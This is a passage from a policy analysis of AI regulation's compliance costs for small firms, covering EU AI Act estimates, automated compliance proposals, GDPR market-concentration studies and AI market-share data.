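Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, found that the Commission's official assessment drew on the study but left out some of its cost categories. The two documents therefore give different estimates, but Mueller had treated them as one. One omitted category was the cost of a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures by which a firm checks its own work. Commission staff argued that most AI companies already had one and that counting it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*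 (2021). Mueller counted it, and for small firms he had the stronger case, because a ten-person start-up is much less likely than a maker of medical scanners to have written procedures for everything.

### What a quality system costs a small firm

Renda and colleagues took the cost of a quality system mainly from a health software expert at Philips, who described a 100-person firm launching one medical device. For smaller firms, they assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs was fixed and the other half rose in proportion to staff. They treated the yearly costs of an audit (€9,000) and a full-time compliance officer (€62,400) as wholly fixed.

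For a firm with *n* employees and no existing system, the first-year cost is then

*F* + *V* × *n*/100

where *F* is between €167,100 and €235,625, and *V* is between €97,300 and €165,825.

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000 to €252,000 | €17,700 to €25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000 to €401,000 | €2,600 to €4,000 |

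The researchers assumed the half-and-half split rather than measuring it, so the table can't confirm that costs are largely fixed. This makes it weaker evidence than it first appears that small firms bear a much heavier burden. A firm of ten would also be unlikely to employ a full-time compliance officer. It would probably give the job to a founder or pay a consultant for a few days a month.

The law has also changed since Renda and colleagues made their estimates. They assumed that an outside body would audit every firm, but the final Act lets most providers in the listed high-risk fields assess themselves. Without the outside assessors' fees, the cost for a 50-person firm falls to between €156,000 and €231,000. For a 50-person firm that already has a quality system, they estimated €159,000 to €202,000. That range includes the compliance officer's salary, although they wrote that such a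 firm would pay for this work anyway. Without the salary, the range is €97,000 to €140,000.

Larger estimates are still in circulation. Mueller warned in a release that a typical small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk system. CEPS thinks he added the top estimate for setting up a quality system, €330,000, to the yearly upkeep of €71,400. The addition is correct, but the total applies to a firm of 100 people that builds its quality system from scratch and pays for every outside audit. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, puts the initial cost for a firm of 50 people at €320,000 to €600,000. The bottom of that range is the top of the researchers' range for a firm of that size.

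Even the lower estimates are large for a new firm. The hiring start-up in the earlier comparison of laws had 20 staff and €3 million in turnover. The same formula, without the outside assessors, would put its first-year cost between €137,000 and €197,000, or roughly 5% to 7% of turnover. The EU's simplified rules for small firms should reduce this cost but probably won't eliminate it. Renda and colleagues also did not estimate the cost of delayed market entry, and some of their interviewees said they might avoid regulated products.

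### The burden as a share of revenue

Pellegrino and colleagues modelled a firm with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and €23.2 million in revenue. They calculated its compliance costs in four ways and got results ranging from 1% to 17% of revenue.

Their first method divides the firm's revenue by €170,000, which gives about 136 AI products, and charges the full €29,277 for each, for a total of about €4 million, or 17% of revenue. The researchers rightly thought this unrealistic, because it would mean that 50 developers produce 136 separate high-risk systems and document every one from scratch. Their second method applies the same calculation only to the research and development budget, which they set at 15% of revenue. That gives €611,000, or 2.7% of revenue.

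The third method, which they preferred, adds up the cost of everything the firm would buy and do to comply. The firm would pay €146,400 a year for software to manage its data, models and quality system, €138,000 for compliance work (4% of its research budget), and €16,800 for certification. The total is €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue. In the fourth version, publicly funded European Digital Innovation Hubs take over some of the work, and the cost drops to €229,444, or 1% of revenue.

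The 4% is the midpoint of a range from 2% to 6%, which the consultants say they based on evidence they had collected. None of the methods includes one-off setup costs or the cost of the risk management system that the Act requires. The true figure is therefore probably above 1.3%, though the omitted costs would have to be very large for it to reach 17%.

All four methods describe the same firm, so they don't show how the burden changes with size. The third can give a rough estimate if the software and certificate costs are treated as fixed. A firm a tenth as large would then pay about €177,000, or 7.6% of revenue, and a firm ten times as large would pay 0.7%. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, since software companies usually charge small customers less.

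### What the developers of large models would pay

All these estimates concern firms that sell AI for particular uses, but The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates costs for developers of general-purpose models. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and based its estimates on the toughest draft then under negotiation, which required testing by independent experts, technical documentation and a quality management system.

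Compliance would cost an estimated 1.3% of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.07% for one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger model needs 33 times the investment, but the compliance cost rises only from about €820,000 to €1.4 million. Documentation and the quality system cost €360,000 for either model. Internal testing takes five people three months for the smaller model and a little over five months for the larger one.

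The Future Society called these costs "negligible", which is fair for OpenAI or Google. It is less convincing for a start-up, because the analysis assumes that every developer buys its own chips and has half of OpenAI's 2022 wage bill. A start-up that rents its chips might spend €8 million on a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, including salaries and failed experiments. Compliance costs of €820,000 would be about 10% of that investment. But under the final Act, a model of that size falls below the threshold for the heaviest duties, so its developer would probably pay much less.

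The start-up with a model of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $40 million in revenue would not avoid compliance costs this way. At the Future Society's rates, it would pay roughly €1 million per model, or about 3% of a year's revenue. That is significant, but it probably wouldn't determine whether the start-up could stay in business.

### When nobody knows what the regulator wants

PerceptIn, founded in California in 2016, makes small self-driving vehicles and has tried to sell them in several countries. In *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, published in Kennedy School Review, Weiyue Wu and Shaoshan Liu describe those attempts from first-hand experience with the company.

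A European city invited PerceptIn to run a pilot and then asked for a plan to reduce risk in 40 scenarios. The company had budgeted 20 days of one person's work, costing $10,000, but used 400 days and $200,000. In China, where no testing standard existed, it had to invent its own tests and spent $25,000 a month simulating real traffic. In Japan, it spent two years and $500,000 on publicity and preparation to win officials' confidence.

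On average, compliance cost $344,000 per deployment, while research and development cost about $150,000. This is the most alarming ratio in any of the accounts, but it is weak evidence about AI rules in general. A vehicle that carries people through traffic needs extensive testing even if no law requires it. Some of the Japanese compliance spending went to marketing, which most firms would not count as compliance. The research figure also seems to cover only the work for each deployment, not the invention of the vehicle.

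Wu and Liu also simulated the finances of a start-up and a technology giant. When they tripled the fixed cost of compliance, the start-up's operating margin fell from 13% to −7%, while the giant's hardly moved. A drop of 20 percentage points means the fixed cost was already 10% of the start-up's revenue before it tripled. The simulation shows how an increase would affect a small firm with fixed costs that high, but it doesn't show whether small firms actually have them.

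The account is much better evidence about the effects of uncertainty. PerceptIn's European bill was 20 times its budget because nobody had told the company in advance what the city would require. A start-up can plan for a $200,000 cost and raise the money, but it may not survive discovering that cost halfway through a project. Wu and Liu blame the lack of standard rules more than the existence of rules, and their evidence supports this.

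Standards reduce this uncertainty, but they cost money to follow. According to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, a firm needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single technical standard, and European bodies were planning about 35 for the AI Act. The article puts the yearly cost of complying through standards at €200,000 or more for small firms. A start-up would not need all 35, but it might have to pay someone to identify the ones it needs.

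### Does the burden always fall as firms grow?

The best American data suggest that the smallest firm does not always have the heaviest burden from regulation as a whole, although the illustration at the start of this section implies otherwise.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, measures how much employers spend on staff who deal with regulation. It combines detailed records of the occupations in American workplaces between 2002 and 2014 with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation to work out how much of each job concerned government rules. For example, a firm with a $5 million wage bill might have a compliance officer on $80,000 who works only on regulation and an accountant on $100,000, a fifth of whose work is on regulation. Its regulatory staff cost is $100,000, or 2% of the wage bill.

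The average firm spent 1.34% of its labour costs on complying with regulation, according to a figure quoted in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026). Trebbi and colleagues found that this share rises with firm size, peaks at around 500 employees and then falls, so it is higher for mid-sized firms than for small or very large ones.

One likely reason is that governments exempt small firms from many rules, and inspectors visit them less often. As a firm grows, more rules apply to it, each with its own fixed cost. Eventually few new rules apply, and further growth spreads the same costs over more people. The opening illustration would show the same pattern if the law exempted firms with less than $50 million in revenue. The burden would be zero at $5 million, 2.1% at $50 million and 0.3% at $500 million.

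The American data are compatible with the claim that a given duty weighs most heavily on the smallest firms it covers. But they also show that a firm's total burden depends on how many duties it has, and that exemptions can shift the heaviest burden from small firms to medium-sized ones. In AI, that burden would fall on a company that has just outgrown its exemption and is starting to compete with the leaders.

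The data may also understate the burden on small firms. If a company of five pays an outside lawyer instead of employing compliance staff, its legal bill doesn't appear in its wages. Firms that never opened because of regulation don't appear in the data at all.

### Costs that reach exempt firms

A law that doesn't cover a start-up can still cost it money through the companies it deals with. A bank that buys high-risk software will ask its suppliers for proof that the software is safe. The AI Act makes some of this compulsory by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on what information and technical help they will give. A three-person company that sells a tool for reading CVs may have no high-risk duties of its own, but it will have to answer its customer's questions.

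Unlike the cost of reporting to a regulator, the cost of answering customers' questionnaires rises with the number of customers. If ten customers each send a small supplier a questionnaire that takes 20 hours to complete, the supplier loses 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. A large supplier can publish one standard answer and tell customers to accept it.

A firm's suppliers can also make compliance harder. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a policy brief on the AI Act, notes that firms have difficulty getting compliance information, particularly when they work with open-source models, which legislators had encouraged them to do. Unlike a commercial supplier, the publisher of an open-weight model may have no contract with the firm and no help desk, so a firm that adapts the model may have to repeat tests that the original developer has already run.

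Renda and colleagues assumed that developers, companies using their systems, and end users would eventually share compliance costs equally. In practice, the split depends on who can refuse a bad contract, and a start-up with one large customer usually can't.

Suppliers can also respond to a law by launching late. The industry group ACT | The App Association commissioned a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 small technology firms. Six in ten of the firms in the EU and Britain said they had faced delays in getting the newest AI models. ACT put the average loss at $109,000 to $375,000 per firm each year.

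That estimate contains a large mistake. Most of it is savings that firms supposedly missed because they didn't have the delayed models. ACT multiplied a typical firm's annual operating expenses ($1.75 million) by the share of firms that save money with AI (85%), the share facing delays (60%), the share of savings that depends on the delayed models (50%) and an allowance for workarounds (70%). The result is 17.85% of expenses, or about $312,000 for a year's delay.

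ACT's calculation treats that 17.85% as if AI would have cut those expenses to zero, but firms in its own survey reported a median saving of 8.9%. Multiplying by that median saving puts the cost of a year's delay at about $28,000 and a three-month delay at about $7,000. Adding ACT's separate estimate of lost revenue, $31,000 to $62,000, brings the total to between $38,000 and $90,000 a year.

This is still a cost for a small firm, if the survey answers are accurate. But the gap with America is smaller than ACT suggests, since 44% of American developers also said regulation had delayed their own launches, compared with 58% in the EU and Britain.

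### Could AI do the compliance work?

Much compliance work consists of reading rules, running tests and writing reports, all of which AI can do. O'Keefe and Frazier call this *automated compliance* in their working paper for the Institute for Law and AI. They expect AI agents to test other models, follow changes in the law, file reports, train staff and correspond with regulators. They agree on this although they say they are generally on opposite sides of the argument about how strictly to regulate AI.

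Compliance software could bring large savings for small firms. In *Reflections on the EU's AI Act and How we Could Make it Even Better* (2022), Haataja and Bryson argued that such firms would probably gain more from this software than from occasional official advice. Haataja had a commercial interest in this claim, as chief executive of Saidot, which sells such software.

The 2021 estimate gives a rough idea of the effect. If AI did 80% of the 343 hours of staff work, the yearly compliance cost per product would fall from €29,277 to about €20,500, or 12% of the development cost. But AI also makes software cheaper to develop. If the development cost halved to €85,000, compliance would be 24% of it, a larger share than without AI. A founder would still be better off because both costs would be lower, but critics could truthfully say that compliance was taking up a growing share of the budget.

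O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some laws should take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with them, a condition they call an *automatability trigger*. Their example is a law that requires permission to export the parameters of certain dangerous models. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so.

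Finding out whether a model meets that description currently takes many hours of expert work. Under the trigger, the law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test was available to every covered firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model. The test would also have to flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and produce a summary that people could check.

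The trigger appeals to small firms because it limits the compliance cost itself. A $10,000 test costs a firm with $5 million in revenue 0.2% of its revenue. Unlike an exemption based on size, the limit still applies after the firm grows. The law could then cover every developer of a dangerous model without driving small ones out of the market.

The law would start too late if the harmful ability arrived before the cheap test. O'Keefe and Frazier concede this, and say that whether to use a trigger depends on whether legislators are more afraid of acting too early or too late. Waiting a year might be acceptable for a rule about hiring software, but it could be disastrous for a rule about pathogens.

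The accuracy condition may also be nearly impossible to verify. A test that misses 1% of dangerous models has about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An official who wanted to be 95% confident that the test met the standard would therefore need to try it on about 300 dangerous models, and the test would have to catch every one. Nobody should build 300 models that help amateurs make pathogens to check a test. Legislators could accept a weaker standard, but then the test would be less reassuring.

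O'Keefe and Frazier hope that a trigger would encourage companies to develop compliance tools, because they would know that a market was coming. It could also discourage them, because the companies best able to build the test are probably the ones that the law would restrict, and they could postpone the law by not building it. Governments could avoid this problem by paying for the test, and O'Keefe and Frazier suggest subsidised computing and advance promises to buy such tools.

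Some compliance costs would remain however good automated tools became. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's parameters, software cannot shorten the wait. Data centre guards have to be there in person. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, are enthusiastic about automation, but they note that an automated checker needs complete and current information about a system, and that verifying information from outside suppliers without direct access remains an open problem. They consider wrongly passing a system an especially serious error, because nobody then fixes the fault. A start-up using dozens of third-party components would still have to find out where they all came from.

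Legislators could apply the trigger only to small developers. Large developers, who can afford human experts, would have to test their models from the first day. Small developers would have to test theirs once a test cost less than $10,000. Until then, a public body could test the few models from small developers that seemed dangerous. The large developers' tests would also provide much of the experience needed to build the cheap test.

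## Has regulation made other markets more concentrated?

Compliance costs can burden small firms without changing who competes in a market. AI laws are too new for anyone to know whether their costs will change who competes, so people who expect AI rules to favour large companies usually point to an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to firms anywhere in the world that serve people in the EU and handle their personal data. Firms must collect no more data than they need, keep it secure, and correct or delete it when people ask. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

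The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016, and regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018. Because so many firms had to comply at once, economists have struggled to find unaffected firms for comparison. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, lists this among the main difficulties and concludes that most but not all studies have found harm to firms.

Harm to competition can mean several things that don't have to happen together. A law could drive out thousands of tiny firms but hardly change concentration if few people used their products. It could also push customers towards the largest firms without stopping anyone from starting a new firm.

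### Concentration among the companies behind websites

A typical website relies on outside vendors to show advertisements, count visitors and host videos. These vendors receive personal data such as visitors' internet addresses, so the GDPR made it riskier for websites to use them.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 websites, drawn from the most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Throughout 2018, the researchers' software repeatedly visited each site, posing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors the site contacted. One week after GDPR enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer vendors. Three quarters of that drop came within two days of the enforcement deadline, so the GDPR almost certainly caused it. Relative concentration among vendors rose by 17%,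 mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

Concentration rises in this way only if websites drop small vendors more readily than large ones. In a hypothetical market with 100 links between websites and vendors, one vendor has 40 links and six others have 10 each, so the HHI is 2,200. If websites cut every vendor's links by 15%, market shares and the HHI stay the same. If they instead cut 15 links evenly from the small vendors alone, the HHI rises by 22%, to about 2,680.

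People who cite the 17% often leave out that vendor use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018. The exception was advertising, where concentration rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports in its abstract that the effects faded. But the R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, an essay from a think tank that favours free markets, gives only the 17%, as evidence of "immediate consolidation".

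The effect may have persisted despite the fading, because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, including in the year before enforcement. If they would otherwise have used 10% more vendors by December 2018, a return to the old level still left them with about 9% fewer than they would have had.

The R Street Institute also argues that large platforms gain because people more readily consent to sharing data with companies they know. That may be true elsewhere, but it does not explain the rise in concentration among vendors, which Johnson and colleagues found did not depend on whether a website asked its visitors for consent. Websites chose the larger vendors, perhaps because these offered better products or seemed less likely to get them into legal trouble.

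In an earlier draft, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) modelled how the risk of a fine affects how much websites buy from vendors. A website with revenue *R* that believes it has a probability *α* of being fined 4% of its revenue expects to lose 0.04*αR*. With $10 million in revenue and a 25% chance of a fine, the expected loss is $100,000. In the model, as *α* rises, websites buy less from vendors, the vendors with the highest costs leave the market first, and the remaining vendors' market shares grow.

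The model can also explain the rebound if websites decided by late 2018 that a fine was unlikely. Regulators issued no fines over websites' use of cookies until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In the 2020 draft, websites' cuts lasted longer in countries with a reputation for strict data regulators, which supports this explanation. If it is right, tougher enforcement might have made the concentration last longer too.

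The way the EU calculates fines may also have mattered. Websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than websites with many European visitors or none. For a site that earns $10 million a year, 2% of it from Europeans, a fine of 4% of worldwide revenue would cost $400,000, twice what it earns from Europeans.

### Entry and exit in app stores

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store, using quarterly data from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

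The third of apps that disappeared had only about 3.3% of total usage, so their loss could have left concentration almost unchanged. If their users had moved to the remaining apps in proportion to each app's size, the HHI would have risen by at most 7%.

The missing new apps may matter more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The share of usage that went to each new generation of apps fell by 45.3%, almost as much as the number of new apps. If developers could predict success, higher costs would have stopped only the failures, and people would have used new apps about as much as before. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps, without counting any benefit from better privacy.

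It is less certain that the GDPR caused all this. In a critique for the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns point out that Google began its first large removal of outdated apps around the same time. The number of apps on Google's store started falling more than a month before the GDPR took effect, while the number on Apple's barely changed.

Either the GDPR or Google's removal of apps could explain several of Janßen and colleagues' findings. Within a quarter, 29.7% of apps that requested sensitive data disappeared, compared with 15.6% of other apps, but Google was also removing apps that took such data without a privacy policy. The apps that disappeared had received few updates, as would be expected if Google removed them for being out of date. Within a year, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. Foreign apps with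 European users also had to comply with the GDPR, so this comparison doesn't rule it out as the cause, but it isn't evidence for it either.

The evidence on entry is stronger, because the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Those cancelled launches alone are too few to explain a 47% fall, although the survey missed developers who had given up altogether. The GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, but nobody knows by how much.

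### Costs, profits and the "25 percent tax"

The R Street Institute repeats another popular claim, that the GDPR works like a "25 percent tax on smaller companies". The phrase comes from Walsh's *GDPR reduced firms' data and computation use*, an article from MIT's business school that summarises *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024).

Demirer and colleagues used a large cloud-computing company's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing than expected from the comparison with the American firms.

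To turn this into a cost, the economists first measured how firms normally respond when the price of storage changes relative to the price of computing. They then calculated what rise in the cost of data would explain the European firms' behaviour. In the February 2026 revision, the average rise is 22.4%. The rise is larger for smaller firms, at 28.6% for the smallest fifth and about 14% for the largest fifth.

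But this is an increase in the cost of *data*, which is a small part of what firms spend. For the average software firm, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The cost of data rises by 28.1%.
2. Firms spend much more on computing than on storing data, so the combined cost of the two rises by only 5.3%.
3. Data and computing together make up about 11.8% of a software firm's spending, so its production costs rise by about 0.62%.

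A software firm with €1 million in production costs would therefore pay about €6,200 more a year, whereas a 25% tax on those costs would be €250,000. The increase is smaller in services (0.16%) and manufacturing (0.08%), but the total across the EU industries in the study is €18.1 billion a year.

The "25 percent tax" is wrong as a statement about companies' total costs, but the total burden on small firms could still be much more than 0.62%. That estimate covers only costs that grow with the amount of data, and leaves out fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer or a lawyer. If the firm in the example spent €30,000 a year on legal advice, that would be almost five times the cost that Demirer and colleagues measured. Their study also excludes multinationals, so it can't be used to compare a start-up with Google.

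The French data protection authority, CNIL (2025), warns that most GDPR studies cover advertising or other digital businesses, so applying their results to the whole economy overstates the cost. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has a reason to prefer low estimates, but the gap between software and manufacturing supports its point.

The R Street Institute's essay also cites a fall in profits of 12% at small IT firms and 4.6% at large ones. These numbers come from an early version of a study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, which Tech Monitor reported at the time. The 2022 working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, put the average fall in profits across all firms at 8%.

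The published estimates are much smaller. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied 276,638 patent-holding firms in 31 countries, excluding EU firms from the main analysis. They compared industries that sold a lot to European consumers with industries that sold little, before and after 2018. Profits fell by 2.1% at the more exposed technology firms, while sales did not change. For all industries combined, they found no statistically significant effect.

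The difference between small and large firms depends on how size is measured. Frey and Presidente found no gap when they used sales, but when they used the number of employees, the effect on small firms was about two percentage points worse. They urge caution because their data include relatively few small firms, and they do not claim to have proved that the GDPR caused the fall in profits. The effect was no longer significant from 2019, which suggests that much of the cost to existing firms was a one-off. A new firm still has to pay its own one-off costs when it starts.

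### Investment in start-ups

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) found that investment in European technology ventures fell relative to investment in American ones soon after the GDPR took effect. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding method, a triple difference.

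Suppose deals in Europe's data-heavy industries fall by 10% while deals in its other industries rise by 5%, a gap of −15 points. The GDPR might not be the cause, because investors everywhere may be losing interest in data-heavy businesses. So the researchers calculate the same gap for the United States. If data-heavy deals there rise by 10% and other deals by 6%, the American gap is +4 points. Subtracting it from the European gap gives an estimated effect of the law of −19 points.

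Using data from 2014 to 2019, Jin and colleagues found that in exposed European industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones had a relative decline of 19.2%. Americans also led fewer rounds, and lead investors tended to be closer to the companies they backed. Perhaps distant investors find it harder to judge whether a start-up complies with an unfamiliar law.

The 19.2% fall applies only to European venture deals with American lead investors. If such deals made up a fifth of the total, their decline would reduce the total number of deals by less than 4%, even if no European investor stepped in. But losing experienced American lead investors could also hurt start-ups by depriving them of the advice and introductions that lead investors often provide, which a count of deals does not measure.

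A newer European law seems to have had the opposite effect. *The impact of markets in crypto-assets regulation on venture capital funding*, a master's thesis (Soares, 2026), compared European cryptocurrency start-ups covered by the EU's new rules with firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. Quarterly venture funding for the European firms rose by 7% to 9% relative to the others. Investors may have valued the certainty, since the rules replaced a patchwork of national ones and let a firm licensed in one EU country operate in every other.

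This is more encouraging for advocates of clear rules than for new firms, because late-stage funding rose by 14% to 17% while early-stage funding showed no significant change. If investors put more money into companies that already have a licence, the law might increase both investment and concentration. The evidence is also thin. The rules for crypto exchanges applied in full only from the end of 2024, and Soares's data end in mid-2025. Hong Kong introduced its own licensing system for exchanges in 2023, so it is a doubtful example of an unregulated market.

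### Innovation

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, most directly challenges the idea that regulation holds Europe back. The United States spends about 3.5% of its GDP on research and development, against 2.2% in the EU. The paper uses data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how much of this gap six factors could explain. Regulation accounted for 1.7% of the gap, with a margin of error from −4.0% to 9.7%. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending each accounted for far more.

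Tomić and Dragičević measured regulation with an index of product-market rules across the whole economy. The index is too broad to isolate the effect of a data law, so their estimate doesn't show that the GDPR had almost no effect. Their six shares also add up to about 155% because the factors overlap, which means the 1.7% can't be treated as a separate part of the gap. The estimate is still useful evidence that regulation in general isn't to blame for most of Europe's shortfall in research.

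They also looked at patents in computer security and encryption, the technologies most closely related to privacy. After the GDPR, the number of applications grew by 22.6% in Europe and 47.4% in the United States. But patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, which tend to be more valuable, grew faster in Europe, by 70.9% compared with 44.2% in the United States.

A privacy law should increase demand for privacy technology, and Frey and Presidente found faster patenting in fields related to the GDPR. But an increase in encryption patents doesn't show whether the law discouraged someone from building a new dating app. It also doesn't show whether the market became more concentrated, because large companies may own most of the patents.

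### Medical devices, banks and cement

Medical devices are a closer comparison to tiered AI rules, because American law sorts them into three classes by risk. A device in the top class, such as an artificial heart valve, usually needs clinical evidence before it can go on sale. For most devices in the middle class, the maker only has to show that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market.

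Parker Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* compares types of medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had moved to a less strictly regulated class with types that had stayed where they were. After the change, more firms entered and innovation increased, especially among small and inexperienced firms. The prices of procedures that used the devices fell, and serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably rise. This is better evidence that heavy duties can keep new firms out than any of the GDPR studies provide, because Rogers had a proper comparison group. But the FDA had chosen devices that it already considered safe enough for lighter rules, so the results would not hold for every device.

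Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) shows that unclear requirements can themselves delay approval. The first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited about seven months (34%) longer than later companies. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approvals became faster once the FDA published objective guidelines. Small firms were less likely to go first, as one would expect if the wait was harder for them to afford.

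Banking is a weaker example than its popularity suggests. The R Street Institute blames the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, for a fall in the number of American community banks from 6,802 in 2012 to 4,750 in 2019. But the number of insured banks and savings institutions had already fallen from about 18,000 in 1984 to fewer than 8,000 in 2010. The institute also says that the Act imposed similar stress-testing requirements on small and large banks, but the Act required stress tests only of banks with more than $10 billion in assets, which is above the limit that the institute's essay uses to define a community bank.

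Before the 2008 financial crisis, Americans founded more than 100 banks a year, but afterwards almost none. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich tried to separate the effect of regulation from other causes by modelling decisions to open banks between 1976 and 2013. They estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because of low interest rates and a weak economy. Regulation may therefore have caused up to a quarter of the decline, which still matters but is much less than you might infer from the raw numbers.

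The American cement industry may be the clearest case of a law protecting established firms. Stephen Ryan found in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012) that the 1990 clean-air rules greatly increased the upfront cost of opening a plant. This reduced the combined gains of customers and producers by between $810 million and $3.2 billion. Existing producers still benefited because they faced fewer new competitors, although counting only compliance costs would have suggested that they lost money.

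### What would carry over to AI?

The GDPR has no minimum size threshold, as Jiménez Hernández points out, so its fixed costs fall on every firm it covers. It is therefore a poor guide to the effects of California's frontier law, which leaves out most start-ups. It is a better guide to the EU's high-risk rules, which don't leave most of them out, so the evidence from the app market is relevant to a 20-person firm that sells hiring software in Europe.

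Exemptions offer less protection when customers choose suppliers to reduce their own legal risk, as websites did in 2018. A bank that is legally responsible for its hiring software may prefer a large developer with a published safety framework and an audit report to an exempt start-up that has neither. The exemption could even hurt the start-up by leaving it with nothing to show the bank. An inexpensive voluntary certificate might help. Concentration could rise more slowly in AI than it did among website vendors but last longer, because a website can remove a vendor's code in an afternoon and restore it months later, while a bank may take months to replace an AI supplier.

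In Johnson and colleagues' model, large fines and uncertain enforcement made websites' reactions worse. The EU AI Act also ties its highest fines to worldwide turnover, so an American developer with few European customers might leave Europe, just as websites with few European visitors made the deepest cuts. The American state laws are less likely to cause this, because their penalties do not depend on turnover.

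The GDPR also made personal data more expensive to use, since every extra record brings more work and more risk. Requiring a developer to publish a safety framework does not make data or chips more expensive for other firms, but restricting the release of open-weight models could make an input more expensive for them. A start-up that adapts such models might lose the free model on which it built its product, even if it is exempt from every duty in the law. Legislators might accept that loss if a model is dangerous enough, but exempting small developers would not prevent it.

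The cement and device cases suggest that duties hurt newcomers most when they apply before the first sale, as the EU's high-risk duties will. Legislators could reduce the EU rules' advantage for older products by setting a deadline for all of these products to comply, not only systems meant for public authorities. They could also follow the FDA's example and publish objective guidelines early, which would help small firms without exempting anyone.

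## How much does regulation add to concentration in AI?

So far, AI laws have probably added very little to concentration among frontier developers, because only a few companies could build frontier models before any of these laws applied. The laws may matter more to small firms that sell AI for hiring or medicine. But the main duties that European law places on those firms haven't taken effect, and early studies have produced conflicting findings about their effects.

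### Where the market is concentrated

AI products depend on a chain of companies. Some design chips, some rent out computing power, some train models and some turn models into products.

Chips are the most concentrated layer. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and chips from Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. A 60% share alone contributes 3,600 points to the HHI. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

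A few companies also own most of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone has about a quarter.

Most developers rent computing power from cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Because three firms split that share, the cloud market is less concentrated than the chip market. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their shares in late 2025 at 29%, 20% and 13%, which gives an HHI of only about 1,400 before counting smaller rivals. Positions are also changing. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon lost three percentage points in a year while Google gained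 three, and that Anthropic and SpaceX, neither of them small, entered the top ten for the first time.

Good market-share figures for frontier models are scarce. The most detailed come from Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic. In December 2025, Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Its estimates for 2023 were 12%, 50% and 7%. The HHI was therefore at least about 2,700 in both years, although the leader changed from OpenAI to Anthropic. These figures exclude consumers, among whom ChatGPT was far ahead.

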